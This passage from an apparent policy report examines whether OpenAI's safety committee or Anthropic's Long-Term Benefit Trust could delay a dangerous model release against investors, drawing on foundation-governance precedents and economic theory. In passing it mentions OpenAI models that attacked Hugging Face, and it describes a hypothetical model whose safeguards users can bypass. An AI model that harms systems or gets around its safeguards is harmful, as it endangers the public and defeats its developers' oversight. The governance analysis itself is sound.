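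The best evidence would be records of what executives wanted before they heard from the committee or the trustees. Emails and drafts would probably show whether management had moved a planned launch date because it expected the committee to object. It would also help to know how long Kolter's two delays lasted, what they cost, and whether the teams building the models had already asked for more time. A single case in which executives argued hard for a release, lost and complied would be stronger evidence than dozens of reviews in which everyone agreed.

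Researchers could also compare OpenAI and Anthropic with Google and Meta, which build advanced models but have no nonprofit or trust electing their boards. If all four companies hold back risky models about equally often, fear of bad publicity, lawsuits and regulators probably explains most of their caution. Another comparison would be between Anthropic's decisions while Kreps's seat was empty and those it makes when the Trust has all four directors. A few months and a handful of releases are too little for a firm conclusion, especially since Anthropic's safeguards were changing at the same time.

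Some of this evidence may become public. OpenAI Group's first annual report on its mission was due around the end of October 2026. Not For Private Gain had asked the company to explain in it when and how the committee had required safety measures or delayed a model. Bonta's lawsuit could reveal more, because his lawyers can demand internal documents and question executives under oath. Kolter disclosed the two delays only because of a lawsuit, six months after he had declined to discuss them.

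## What happened at other companies controlled by foundations or mission boards?

A foundation that holds most of a company's votes can replace its directors within weeks, as the Novo Nordisk Foundation did in 2025. Boards that relied on an owner's promise to respect a mission have been much less effective. But no foundation or mission board in the five precedents discussed here made a decision that cost investors a great deal and saw it carried out, so these cases offer only indirect evidence about OpenAI and Anthropic.

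### Foundation-owned companies in Denmark

An industrial foundation is a nonprofit that owns a business, and its charter usually makes preserving that business its main aim. Bosch and Rolex have such owners, but the form is most common in Denmark. *Industrial foundations as long-term owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared 394 foundation-owned Danish companies with about 50,000 others, using accounts from 2003 to 2012. It left out financial firms and very small companies.

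They estimated that 30% of the foundation-owned companies survived beyond 40 years, compared with 10% of the others. This comparison is biased in the foundations' favor, because a founder often hands over a company only after about 30 years, by which time the weakest companies of the same age have already failed. But the gap was just as striking among companies that had reached 30. About 70% of those owned by foundations survived to 60, compared with only 20% of the others.

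The foundation-owned companies also borrowed less, and their managers left less often after adjusting for the number of managers. A loss-making year increased departures more than it did at other companies, which suggests that these foundations are not simply passive owners. But when Thomsen and colleagues compared them only with family-owned companies, they found no significant difference in how often companies closed or were taken over. Having a patient owner of any kind may therefore explain part of the result.

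The 2018 study did not test whether foundation ownership makes companies more profitable. *Foundation Ownership and Economic Performance* (Thomsen, 1996) tested this using the accounts of the 300 largest Danish companies from 1982 to 1992. It found that foundation-owned companies did slightly better than companies with private owners or many small stockholders. This is some evidence against the fear that a company will decline if its owner has no personal interest in profit. But founders may choose this form for companies that are already stable and profitable, a possibility Thomsen and colleagues acknowledge they could not rule out. They advise against forcing companies to adopt foundation ownership.

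These figures don't show how a foundation would handle a rare and expensive safety decision. A company's accounts record losses and closures, but not an owner's decision to keep a dangerous product off the market. Such decisions may also be too rare to study this way. If one company in a thousand faced one each year, a sample of 394 companies over ten years would contain about four cases, far too few for a useful comparison.

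A Danish foundation usually fulfills its charter by keeping its company alive, whereas OpenAI's nonprofit could in principle have to let the company fail for humanity's sake, as Helen Toner argued in 2023. A high survival rate among foundation-owned companies is no evidence that a foundation would let its company fail for such a reason, and one whose main duty is to preserve the company would probably refuse.

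### Novo Nordisk's new board

The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls 77% of the votes in the Danish drugmaker Novo Nordisk, according to Asianet Newsable. Deccan Herald reported that in 2025 the company was trying to revive sales of its weight-loss drug Wegovy and had appointed a new chief executive. The company's board wanted to add a few directors with new skills and keep most of the others, but the Foundation wanted a more thorough change.

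On October 21, Novo Nordisk (2025) announced that its board and the Foundation had failed to agree. The Foundation had a majority of the votes, so the board called a special stockholders' meeting, and seven of its twelve members, including the chair, Helge Lund, said they would not stand for reelection. The Novo Nordisk Foundation (2025) proposed its own chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, to replace Lund. Stockholders elected him and three other new directors on November 14, 24 days after the announcement.

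The directors did not go to court or campaign for votes, because they could tell they would lose. A controlling body with undisputed legal power should be able to prevail without such a fight. But the Foundation used its power for a commercial purpose. Sørensen said his task was to help management "regain its competitive leadership", according to Novo Nordisk (2025). Other investors may have disliked the sudden change, but they also wanted the company to sell more drugs. The Foundation overruled the directors, but there is no sign that it asked investors to give up any money.

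The dispute was possible because the boards of the Foundation and the company had mostly different members. Sørensen now chairs both boards, but BioSpace reported that he told investors the Foundation did not want to be so involved in the long run. Such an overlap is normal at OpenAI, so if the OpenAI Foundation wanted to replace the company's directors, as Novo Nordisk's owner did, most of the Foundation's board members would be voting on their own seats.

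### The Hershey sale that Pennsylvania stopped

The Milton Hershey School Trust supports a school for needy children in Pennsylvania and controls the chocolate maker Hershey. In July 2002 its trustees announced that they would sell the controlling stake to diversify the Trust's investments. Hershey's stock jumped from $62.50 to $78.30 (Klick and Sitkoff, 2008, *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*). Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was running for governor, said the sale would harm the local community. He obtained a preliminary injunction, the trustees abandoned the sale, and the stock fell to $65.

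The trustees and the investors were on the same side in this case, and a public official with no special right over the company defeated both. The Middle Market explains that the case was fought under trust and charity law, mainly against the Trust and not Hershey's board. The case is encouraging for anyone who hopes an attorney general could stop the OpenAI Foundation from giving up control. California's 21 days' notice does not include a veto, but Fisher had no veto either and instead persuaded a judge to act before the sale went through. Anthropic's Trust is not a charity, so nobody could use this route against its trustees.

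The case also shows that an attorney general's intervention can be expensive for the charity he is supposed to protect. Klick and Sitkoff estimate that blocking the sale destroyed about $2.7 billion of stockholders' wealth. According to Harvard Law School's summary of their work, the Trust lost roughly $850 million, which could have helped the children it supports. These estimates are based on share prices, so they leave out whatever jobs and local ties the town would have lost if the sale had gone through.

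Fisher argued in court that "the public is the ultimate beneficiary of all charitable trusts", according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Milton Hershey's Trust*, which is highly critical of him. The argument is hard to dismiss when a charity's purpose is to benefit all of humanity. But somebody has to decide what the public needs, and in 2002 that was Fisher, who was running for office in the state where the company had its factories.

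### Ben & Jerry's and its owners

When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it promised an independent board "primary responsibility" for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand. The most detailed account of the agreement is Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), a brief that the foundation and the independent directors filed against the owners. According to the brief, the board could stop the chief executive from introducing a product, approving marketing or licensing the trademark. Independent directors chose their own successors, and Unilever could remove an independent director only if a majority of them asked in writing. Unilever's chief counsel at the time said the board was permanent and that Unilever could not simply wait for it to go away.

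The independent directors of Ben & Jerry's held no controlling shares. The company is a wholly owned subsidiary, and its *How We're Structured* describes the board as "not a governing body in the conventional sense".

For two decades this seems to have mattered little. According to the brief, the board prevented the closure of a plant in Vermont, resisted cheaper ingredients and adopted standards that excluded genetically modified ones. If so, the board overrode its owner several times on a small scale. But Unilever may not have minded much, because these decisions suited a brand that markets its ice cream partly on its principles.

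Ben & Jerry's board decided in 2021 to stop sales in the Israeli-occupied West Bank, which drew Unilever into a bitter political conflict. Fortune (2022) reported that Unilever arranged to sell the brand's rights there to an Israeli businessman, Avi Zinger, and that Ben & Jerry's sued to stop the deal. In the December 2022 settlement, Unilever promised to respect the board's authority and make several payments, but the sale stood.

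The two sides were soon fighting again, over statements about Gaza and Donald Trump that the board says Unilever blocked. The independent directors filed a second lawsuit in November 2024. In their brief, they allege that Peter ter Kulve, who ran Unilever's ice-cream business, had threatened Ben & Jerry's chief executive over the board's conduct: "I will get rid of them or fire you if they don't change." Stempel reports in *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism* that Unilever denies censoring Ben & Jerry's and says the chief executive resigned voluntarily. Chapman (2025) reports in *Jerry of Ben & Jerry's quits, claiming Unilever has destroyed 'independence'* that the co-founder Jerry Greenfield left in September 2025, after 47 years, because he thought the company had lost its independence.

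Unilever spun off its ice-cream business as the Magnum Ice Cream Company in December 2025. Within days, Magnum limited Ben & Jerry's directors to nine years of service, including years already served. Three directors, including the chair, Anuradha Mittal, had reached the limit. By late January, six of the eight board members had left and the other two had links to Magnum or Unilever, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026).

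The agreement restricted the removal of directors, but Magnum argued that it had only changed who was eligible to serve. A press release from Ben & Jerry's described the term limit as best practice and in line with its parent's own rules. That argument has some merit, because a board that picks its own members can easily keep them too long. But Magnum could have applied the limit only to future terms. Instead, it applied the limit retroactively during a lawsuit, which allowed it to remove the people who were suing.

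Magnum also had leverage because it controlled funding for Ben & Jerry's charitable arm, the Ben & Jerry's Foundation. According to the brief, the foundation received more than $68 million from Unilever over 24 years. During the lawsuit, Unilever ordered its first audit of the foundation and withheld most of a year's funding. Magnum later demanded term limits for the foundation's trustees and restrictions on their criticism of the company. *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored* (Harvey, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the foundation said its operations were at risk, while Magnum said it was "firmly committed" to funding it.

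Federal judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the lawsuit's ten claims and part of an eighth on August 21, 2026. He ruled that the independent directors could not sue on the company's behalf because the merger agreement listed their powers "exhaustively" and did not include that one (quoted in DairyReporter, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever*, 2026). The directors can still challenge the new eligibility rules and pursue missed payments.

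Five days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's announced three new independent directors, whose experience includes civil rights and free speech (Mirza, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission*). It also signalled that it would replace its foundation entirely. The other co-founder, Ben Cohen, said the company had appointed the directors improperly (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*). A spokesperson replied that the appointments followed the merger agreement.

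Magnum has since accused Mittal of being "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional", according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). Mittal is suing Magnum and Unilever for defamation. The new directors may turn out to be outspoken, but what happened to their predecessors could discourage them.

### DeepMind's request and Meta's purpose trust

Google bought the British AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014. DeepMind's leaders then spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, of the kind nonprofits use, because they thought no single company should control powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks without an agreement. Any competitor would have liked to hire DeepMind's researchers, but Google already owned the laboratory and paid for its work, so Google had little reason to give up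 control.

Timing may explain part of the difference between DeepMind and OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic both wrote mission control into their early investment terms, so people who disliked it could decline to invest. DeepMind's leaders were asking an existing owner to give up some control.

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, created the Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews its decisions about what people may post. It funds the board through a Delaware purpose trust, the same legal form as Anthropic's Trust. Under the Oversight Board Trust's *Deed of Amendment* (2023), Meta can't revoke the trust, and the trustees must protect the board's independent judgment. Meta also says it "intend[s] to follow" the board's decisions on individual pieces of content. The board can only give advice on Meta's wider content policies.

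Besides cash, the trust's main asset is a company that runs Meta's Oversight Board. The deed gives the trustees no say in electing Meta's directors. They need Meta's consent to amend the trust's terms or to invest its money anywhere except one money-market fund. With narrow exceptions, nobody has to give the trust more money, so Meta could let an unpopular board's funds run out without interfering with its independence.

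The Oversight Board can bind Meta only on decisions that cost the company almost nothing, such as restoring a deleted post. It can't bind Meta on a new policy about what its platforms show people, which could cost billions. The term "purpose trust" is also a poor guide to a body's power, since the trustees of one such trust elect most of Anthropic's directors, while the trustees of another have no say in electing Meta's.

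### Which features went with success

The table compares the five precedents with OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's ownership share is the one it reported when its restructuring closed in October 2025.

| Body | Voting shares | Independent income | Scope of authority | Could staff leave for a rival? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novo Nordisk Foundation | 77% of votes | Yes, from its investments | Electing directors | Yes, but no known threat to | Replaced most of the board |
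| Hershey Trust | Controlling stake | Yes, mainly from Hershey | Electing directors, selling its stake | Played no known part | State stopped the sale |
| Ben & Jerry's independent board | None | No | Social mission and brand | Yes, but the brand would stay | Lost its original independent directors |
| DeepMind's proposed structure | None | No | Google never agreed to any | Yes | Google refused |
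| Meta's Oversight Board | None | No | Individual content decisions | Played no known part | Binding power stayed narrow |
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% stake, plus special shares that appoint all directors | Yes, but nearly all its wealth is in OpenAI | Appointing directors, halting releases on safety grounds | Yes, as in 2023 | Dismissal of Altman failed in 2023 |
| Anthropic's Trust | One share that elects four of seven directors | None from its share | Electing those directors, giving advice | Yes | No known dispute |

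Voting shares were the best predictor of success in these five cases. The Novo Nordisk Foundation won in 24 days, while the former directors of Ben & Jerry's were still in court almost two years after they sued. A body that can replace directors can act faster because it doesn't have to convince a judge that they broke a promise. Speed would matter even more to a body that wanted to stop an AI model due for release within a week. The cases were chosen for their variety, so they can't show how often voting control succeeds.

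The effect of independent income is harder to judge, because the two bodies that had it also had voting control. The fight over the Ben & Jerry's Foundation suggests that it matters a good deal once a dispute has started. The OpenAI Foundation has its own money, but this gives it a financial interest in the company's growth. Anthropic's Trust has neither, so its trustees would need a guaranteed budget to hire lawyers or technical experts during a dispute with the company.

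Owners accepted a foundation's or mission board's authority most readily when it was narrow, probably because they gave up little. The Ben & Jerry's agreement tried to separate mission from commerce, but the company's independent board and Unilever each claimed the decision about West Bank sales. OpenAI's rule that directors consider only the mission on safety and security issues could lead to similar disputes. The OpenAI Foundation is in a better position to win them than the Ben & Jerry's board was, because it appoints the directors who interpret the rule.

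These precedents are least useful for judging what happens when staff can leave. Ben & Jerry's kept its brand when its co-founder quit, and a drugmaker would keep its patents and factories. An AI company would keep its models and computers, but it depends heavily on a few hundred people whom competitors are eager to hire. That is why OpenAI's board lost the 2023 dispute over firing Sam Altman, despite having more legal control than most of these foundations and mission boards had. The Novo Nordisk Foundation never faced a similar threat, so its success is weak evidence that voting control would be enough at an AI company.

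The OpenAI Foundation has some protection against the method Magnum used, because its consent rights over bylaw changes should cover an eligibility rule aimed at the directors it appoints. Anthropic's trustees would want similar protection against changes such as a retroactive term limit for the directors they elect.

The Novo Nordisk Foundation, led by Sørensen, replaced Novo Nordisk's chair along with most of the board. The Trust also couldn't do this at Anthropic, because the trustees can't remove the chair, Daniela Amodei, who is a founder.

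## Could either body halt a major model release against investors' wishes?

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could probably delay a major release by six months if most of its members were determined to. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust would find this harder, because it can't order a delay itself and would need all four directors it elects to vote for it. At both companies, an attempt to delay a release is more likely to fail before anyone orders the delay than after, because the people who want to release the model also know the most about it.

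Suppose one of the companies plans to release a finished flagship model in two weeks. Late tests suggest that the model could help attackers shut down hospitals or power stations, and that users can sometimes get around its safeguards. Executives think the safeguards are good enough, but several of the company's safety researchers disagree, and the controlling body wants to wait six months for better ones. The disagreement matters because executives who think a model isn't ready will hold it back themselves, as OpenAI's did with GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported.

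### What six months would cost

The company could keep selling its older models during the delay, but some customers would move to competitors. For illustration, the table assumes that revenue falls by 25% for two quarters and that costs stay the same. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). OpenAI reportedly took in $10 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026).

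| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue per quarter | $17 billion | $10 billion |
| Revenue lost in six months | $8.5 billion | $5 billion |
| Operating loss per quarter without a delay | $0.6 billion | $10.9 billion (adjusted) |
| Operating loss per quarter during the delay | $4.8 billion | $13.4 billion |
| Loss to all shareholders if the company's value falls by 10% | $150 billion | $125 billion |

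A 25% drop in revenue is a harsh assumption. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's models were weaker than its rivals' for part of the third quarter, yet its revenue grew by about 45% that quarter. But growth makes a delay more expensive. If Anthropic's revenue would otherwise have kept growing by 45% a quarter, losing 25% of it for six months would cost about $15 billion.

Anthropic could afford either sum. It had $131 billion on hand in October, by Mowshowitz's count, and its share sales in November brought in up to $120 billion more. Its spending commitments are a bigger worry. They total roughly $895 billion, mostly for computing, or about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Unless the payments stretch over decades, Anthropic can make them only if it grows several times over or raises more money from investors. Losing $8.5 billion would hardly affect its ability to meet these commitments,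 but a loss of investor confidence in its growth could.

OpenAI has less financial room to delay a release. The $11 billion it was reportedly raising in November would cover about three months of losses at the third-quarter rate, so it might well have to ask investors for more money during the delay.

Investors would lose far more from a fall in the company's value than from the lost sales. Six months of missing revenue would not by itself justify a 10% fall, but investors would also learn from the first successful override that the controlling body is willing to use its power, and would have to allow for another.

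### Finding out in time

The legal right to make a decision doesn't always bring control over it. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control "real authority". In their economic model, a subordinate studies several projects and recommends the one he likes best. His superior can always overrule him. If she has managed to study the projects too, she chooses the one she prefers. Otherwise he has real authority, because she accepts his recommendation rather than risk picking something worse herself.

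A subordinate makes the decision when he is informed and his superior is not. The probability of this is (1 − E) × e, where E is the chance that the superior is informed and e the chance that the subordinate is. Suppose OpenAI's executives always understand a new model, and the committee understands it well enough to form its own opinion one time in five. The executives would then decide 80% of releases in practice, even though the committee has formal authority over all of them. If better information let the committee form its own opinion three times in five, the executives would decide only 40%.

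Aghion and Tirole identify several conditions that shift real authority to subordinates, and the release scenario meets most of them. The superior is overloaded, as part-time directors usually are. The decision is urgent, with a launch two weeks away. Several superiors must agree before they can intervene, as the Trust's four directors must at Anthropic. Aghion and Tirole compare company directors to the outside members of a thesis jury, who usually have to accept the thesis if they get involved only after it is written. A committee that first looks at a model after training is in a similar position.

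However, in the model, the superior gets at least some benefit from the project her subordinate prefers. That assumption is reasonable for a new factory, but a committee member who suspects that a release could kill thousands of people should prefer no release to one she doesn't understand. If its approval right works as intended, OpenAI's committee can act on that preference by asking for more data before approving a release, as it has done before. The committee's ignorance therefore helps OpenAI's executives only while the committee trusts their judgment. The Trust's ignorance helps Anthropic's executives more, because the Trust can't block a release by withholding approval.

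The obvious fix is to give both bodies their own technical staff. The OpenAI Foundation is already entitled to technical support and to use the company's models and programming tools, according to the Delaware Department of Justice, so its staff could run tests without building a laboratory. The Trust would need a larger budget, since Fried and Reiter understood in May 2026 that it receives only a modest amount from Anthropic to cover its expenses. Thirty specialists at $2 million each would cost $60 million a year, about 1% of the revenue OpenAI would lose in the scenario.

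The main drawback of independent staff is probably a loss of trust. Aghion and Tirole show that closer supervision can weaken a subordinate's initiative. If his goals differ enough from his superior's, he may also tell her less, for fear of how she will use the information. Executives who expect the committee's experts to look for reasons to stop a release might order fewer tests or put less in writing. The experts couldn't rely on executives to volunteer bad news, so they would need direct access to the company's systems.

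### Deciding to act

Even well-informed directors have to decide how much danger justifies losing billions of dollars. Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, describe a company that can choose between a "clean" action and a more profitable "dirty" one that harms outsiders. A decision-maker gives outsiders' losses some weight between 0 and 1, where 1 means that she cares about them as much as about the company's profit. She chooses the clean action if

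weight on outsiders' losses > extra profit from the dirty action ÷ damage to outsiders.

In the scenario, releasing the model now is the dirty action. Suppose it could lead to an attack causing $500 billion of damage, and a six-month delay would prevent that attack. Anthropic's extra profit from releasing now is at most the $8.5 billion of revenue.

| Chance of the attack | Expected damage | Weight needed to favour a delay |
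|---|---|---|
| 5% | $25 billion | More than 0.34 |
| 2% | $10 billion | More than 0.85 |
| 1% | $5 billion | No weight is enough |

This leaves out a lot, including deaths and the good the model might do. But it shows that a moderately public-spirited director would delay the release at a 5% risk, while a perfectly public-spirited one would allow it at 1%. No test can reliably tell a 1% risk from a 5% one. Because executives and their staff produce the estimates, executives can win the argument by being a little optimistic, without lying about the results.

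Under the mission-only rule, OpenAI's directors should leave the $5 billion out of this calculation. Anthropic has no such rule. Fried and Reiter point out that its trustees and the directors they elect are never required to ignore investors' interests and could choose to put those interests first.

Fried and Reiter still doubt that OpenAI's directors will hold back its AI in the near future. They assume that OpenAI chose its current directors partly because it expected them to behave differently from the directors of 2023. They also note that the Foundation's directors decide which causes it funds, and so lose some influence when the company earns less. Their first reason has weakened since Paul Christiano joined the committee in September 2026, because he seems more likely than most directors to vote for a delay.

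Competition gives directors a more respectable reason to allow the release. If a rival is going to release an equally capable model in two months, a six-month delay protects the public for only two. Hart and Zingales raise this problem for a company whose only competitor has already chosen a harmful action. If the company refuses to do the same, it may lose the whole market to the competitor, and the harm may happen anyway. They ask whether it is acceptable to do harm that others would do if you didn't, and leave the question open.

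The argument that a delay is pointless is convincing when the danger comes from an ability that every leading model will soon have, but much less so when it comes from a fault in one company's safeguards. A rival's release doesn't repair the fault, and attackers would have two models to choose from. The directors should therefore ask which kind of danger the tests have found before they accept the argument.

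Directors would be less likely to give in quietly if their decisions were public. Tallarita (2024), in *Who Will Enforce AI's Social Purpose*, argues that outsiders can't judge directors' character, so AI companies should be as open as listed companies about matters such as ownership, executive pay and major contracts. OpenAI's committee and Anthropic's board could go further and publish, for each major model, the changes they asked for and each member's vote. A director who let a dangerous model through would then have to defend her vote. The main drawback is that attackers could learn what the model can do from a detailed explanation. Members might also speak less freely. Publishing the reasons six months later would reduce the first problem, but probably not the second.

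### Giving the order

At OpenAI, three votes would probably be enough to order the delay, assuming the Safety and Security Committee now has five members. The committee could meet and vote within days. Fried and Reiter point to a definition in the attorneys general's terms that makes the order difficult to challenge. OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission on "safety and security issues", which are defined to include "all actions and decisions" of the committee's members. Once the committee has ordered a delay, the directors can't weigh investors' money against it.

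OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation also shields directors and officers from liability for following the mission-only rule or helping others follow it. Investors who lost money because of the delay would therefore have little hope of winning damages from them.

The Foundation's board could still undo the order by changing the committee's authority, and nine of its eleven directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board. Separating the two boards would remove most of this risk. If seven of the eleven had no seat at the company, for example, directors responsible for its sales could no longer outvote the rest. But directors without a company seat would know less about the business and depend more on what executives told them, so the Foundation might have less real authority despite being more independent.

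Anthropic wrote in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it wanted directors who would balance profit and the public benefit well at "key junctures" with consequences far beyond the company. Releasing a model that might help attackers shut down hospitals would surely be such a juncture. The trustees can advise executives against such a release, but if the executives disagree, the trustees have to work through the board.

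If all four of the Trust's directors favour the delay, they can forbid the release within days. If one of them sides with the executives, removing her would only produce a tie, so the trustees would also have to appoint a successor who takes the seat immediately and votes for the delay.

The trustees might be able to remove one director and elect another on the same day. Fried and Reiter read the certificate in force before the listing as allowing the trustees to remove their directors at any time without giving a reason, though they had not seen the trust agreement, which could have added restrictions. In practice, the trustees have been much slower. The seat Jay Kreps left in May 2026 was still empty on October 7, almost five months later. If replacing a director took that long, the model would be on sale for most of the six months the trustees wanted to delay it. An employee vote on the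 "designated" director could add more time.

| Route to a delay | Who has to agree | Possible time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's committee orders it | Three of five members | Days |
| Anthropic's board votes for it | All four of the Trust's directors | Days |
| The trustees replace a director first | The trustees and a willing successor | A day with a candidate ready, about five months at the pace of 2026 |
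| Anthropic's safety and risk committee orders it | Its two members, if the board has given them the power | Hours or days |

Fried and Reiter describe a rule that some board decisions needed either 61% of the directors or the agreement of the director elected by investors. The Trust's majority, four of seven directors (57%), could not have made those decisions alone. The rule seems to be gone, since loops found that it was no longer in the certificate by October 2026.

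Anthropic's safety and risk committee could act sooner than the trustees. Its two members, both elected by the Trust, could question the researchers on the day the test results arrived. But Anthropic has not announced that the committee can stop a release. The board could give it that power, for example with a rule that no flagship model goes on sale until the committee has approved it or 30 days have passed. The four Trust directors have enough votes to adopt such a rule, which would be easier to do well ahead of a launch than in the two weeks before it. The main drawback is that two people without a background in AI safety could delay the company's most important product.

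The trustees could also keep a list of candidates they had already checked for conflicts of interest. That would take little effort, but a director who knew a replacement was ready might feel less free to use her own judgment.

### Getting people to comply

A delay is easier to enforce than most orders because no one has to carry it out. No successor has to take over, and the researchers can keep working on the model. OpenAI's staff experienced a milder version in the summer of 2026, when the company slowed its development and releases over security concerns (Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs*). There was no known revolt like the one in November 2023. But OpenAI's own executives made that decision, and staff might react differently if part-time directors overruled the executives.

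Executives are more likely to look for exceptions to the order than to defy it openly. They could offer the model to a few thousand selected customers as a "research preview", or release a slightly smaller version under another name. The order would have to define a release clearly enough to cover both, and someone who understood the technology would have to check compliance.

A halt would also have to address the company's own use of the model. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Executives would find a delay that covered only sales easier to accept, because Anthropic could still use the model to build better AI. But the public would remain exposed to whatever the model did inside the company. For example, OpenAI had not released the models that attacked Hugging Face in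 July 2026.

Staff have their own money at stake. An employee with $5 million in shares would lose $500,000 on paper if the company's value fell by 10%. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* describes this pressure from "superstakeholders", and limiting stockholders' power does not reduce it. Anthropic and OpenAI could pay safety staff and senior executives more in cash, but they might lose people to competitors who still offered shares.

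Fried and Reiter think OpenAI's directors may hesitate to stop a project because its key engineers could take it to another company or start their own. The danger would then move to a company that might have no controlling body. But an engineer who only wants to see her work released has little reason to resign over a six-month delay, because rebuilding a flagship model elsewhere would probably take longer. Resigning would make more sense if the halt were permanent.

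### Pressure from people without votes

Investors can't cancel an order from OpenAI's committee to delay a release, and outside investors can't outvote Anthropic's founders. At either company, investors would instead try to make the delay so expensive that the directors ended it early.

Investors have the most direct influence when they provide new funding. According to Fried and Reiter, OpenAI seems to have planned its 2025 conversion partly because the Japanese investor SoftBank would provide new money only if the company removed its cap on profits. SoftBank needed no votes to help bring about the largest change in OpenAI's structure since 2019. An investor could just as easily make its next payment depend on a release date. OpenAI would find this hard to refuse while it loses more than $10 billion a quarter, but Anthropic has far more cash and could wait.

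Anthropic's shares now trade every working day, so employees, journalists and directors would see the price fall within minutes of the company announcing a halt. A lower price also makes it more expensive to pay staff in shares, because the company has to give each person more of them. OpenAI is not listed, so the damage to its value might not become clear until it next sold shares.

Suppliers can apply pressure in other ways. Anthropic must pay much of its computing bill whether or not the new model is on sale. A supplier short of chips could favour a customer that was growing faster. Google, which invests in Anthropic and competes with it, might lose from the delay as an investor but gain as a rival. Lenders could charge more interest, or invoke conditions in their contracts if revenue fell too far.

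These pressures would last for the whole six months. Each time a competitor released a model or the researchers improved a safeguard, someone would ask whether the company still had to wait, and the directors who voted for the delay would have to defend it again, perhaps during a funding round. The most likely failure is therefore a compromise that everyone can call a success, such as shortening the delay to six weeks.

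Hart and Zingales's theory of "amoral drift", which concerns takeovers of scrupulous companies, suggests a broader reason why such pressure succeeds. In their example, a company can make $100 of profit without polluting, or $150 with pollution that does $60 of damage. Society is better off without the pollution, since $150 minus $60 is only $90. But a buyer who cares only about money can offer stockholders $120 for the company and announce that once he has a majority, he will force out the remaining stockholders for $110. Even small stockholders who would have voted against pollution then take the $120, and the buyer pollutes and makes $30.

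The theory also explains why nobody buys a polluting company to clean it up. A public-spirited buyer would have to pay $150 for a company that makes $100 after he cleans it up. Likewise, in the release scenario, no one is likely to offer Anthropic $8.5 billion to wait.

As a theory about takeovers, amoral drift fits OpenAI and Anthropic badly. By 2017, Hart and Zingales thought such takeovers had largely ended in the United States. Delaware's courts had made it difficult to pay the last stockholders much less than the first, and companies had defences that in effect forced a bidder to win a vote. OpenAI and Anthropic have stronger defences. A bidder can't buy OpenAI without the Foundation's consent, or win a stockholder vote at Anthropic if the founders unite against it.

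A company can also drift from its mission without a takeover. OpenAI and Anthropic both need money, chips and researchers, and they compete for them with companies that have no mission to protect. OpenAI lifted its profit cap, and Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training if its safeguards fell behind. Both changes pleased investors, although no bidder had threatened either company. These cases support the view in *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* that the pressure now comes mainly from the people and companies an AI developer depends on. They can't prove it, since Anthropic also had a safety argument for its change.

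Hart and Zingales suggest letting stockholders vote on such questions. A stockholder who thinks her vote might decide the matter feels responsible for the result, and may choose the clean option even though she would happily own shares in a dirty company. This remedy is hard to use at OpenAI and Anthropic, because the companies are set up so that outside investors could almost never decide a vote. Limiting investors' voting power protects the mission from those who care only about profit, but it also prevents anyone from finding out how many would support a delay.

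Tallarita doubts that a company can solve the problem alone. Directors who don't answer to investors can still abandon the mission, and no contract can specify how they should act in every case. He proposes giving outsiders real powers and strong reasons to enforce the company's promises, though he admits the problem may be insoluble. A state veto would be one version. For example, if OpenAI's committee ordered a delay, the company might need the consent of California's attorney general to end it early. Investors would then gain little by pressuring the committee to give in. But attorneys general are busy and short of staff, as Tallarita points out, and few of their lawyers can judge whether a model is safe. An attorney general running for office might also grant or refuse consent for political reasons.

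A binding law could require every leading AI company, including Google and Meta, to meet the same safety standard before a release. It would weaken the argument that a rival will release the model anyway, which no change to one company's board can do. Fried and Reiter think controlling bodies at one or two companies will bring little benefit to society, because competitors will take up whatever those companies abandon.

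The main drawback of a law is that it is slow and hard to get right. Legislators would have to define a dangerous model in terms that would still make sense two years later, and a bad definition could block useful products while missing dangerous ones. The law might not reach foreign developers. Hart and Zingales are not optimistic about the political process in general, and Fried and Reiter doubt that governments can keep up with AI. Tallarita agrees that regulating AI is difficult but warns policymakers that relying on companies to regulate themselves could be "a fatal mistake".

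### Would the delay hold?

The best argument that a halt would hold is that ignoring a written order would be dangerous. If OpenAI released the model despite its safety committee's order and an attack followed, victims' lawyers would quote the order in court. California is already suing the company over its security, and large customers would probably hesitate to use a model that OpenAI's own safety committee had tried to stop. At Anthropic, the founders' control of the general vote would keep outside investors from retaliating against the board, and the company has enough cash to wait. A six-month halt would also be short enough for staff and investors to still expect their money back.

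The best argument that a halt would fail is that the directors would never order it, or would not keep it in place. Executives would have had months to form an opinion, while the directors would have had two weeks. The executives would need to persuade only one of the Trust's four directors, or three members of OpenAI's committee, that the risk was closer to 1% than to 5%. If they lost, they could return a month later with better safeguards and a worried investor. The model could go on sale four months early without anyone breaking a rule.

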